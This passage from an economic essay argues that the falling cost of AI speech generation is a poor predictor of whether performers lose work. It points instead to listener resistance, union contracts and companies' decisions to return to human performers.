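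Elsewhere, resistance to AI has grown or persisted. Audiobook listeners have become less willing to try AI narration, and games with AI labels on Steam still trail other games in reviews. These trends could reverse, but a forecaster who assumes they will needs to say when.

Rules can also come before the technology is in use. American actors won restrictions on digital replicas in 2023, and by 2026 they had terms for synthetic performers, which studios said they had not yet used. Performers with a contract up for renewal can bargain before the technology works, an opportunity micro-drama actors did not have.

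### The case against forecasting from cost

If a price is already close to zero, it cannot be what holds a producer back. Speech provides the clearest evidence. Generated narration has cost almost nothing since 2018, yet AI-narrated books still earn only a tiny share of American audiobook revenue.

Publishers could have saved about $276 an hour even after paying someone to check the recording. Listeners' reluctance and authors' contracts are more likely obstacles than cost, and lower prices from a provider don't change either of them.

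Companies have also gone back to hiring people while generation was getting cheaper, as Embark did for some lines in *Arc Raiders* and Coca-Cola for its Christmas campaign. These are only two companies, and both still use AI elsewhere, but a forecast based on the price curve would have predicted the opposite of both decisions.

The argument is weaker against full cost than against list price. Most of the remaining expense is human labour for checking, editing and sorting attempts, and better software could do much of that work. If it halved the $3,600 of human work on the invented film dub, the distributor would save $1,800, ten times what it would save if generation were free. The price of generated speech would not reflect that saving. The software would also take work from the translators and editors who have so far kept their jobs through the change.

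The list price still limits some uses, such as low-budget AI dramas and game characters that talk freely with every player. Cheaper generation would probably increase both quickly, but mostly by adding material that would not otherwise have been made, so the increase would be poor evidence that performers had lost work.
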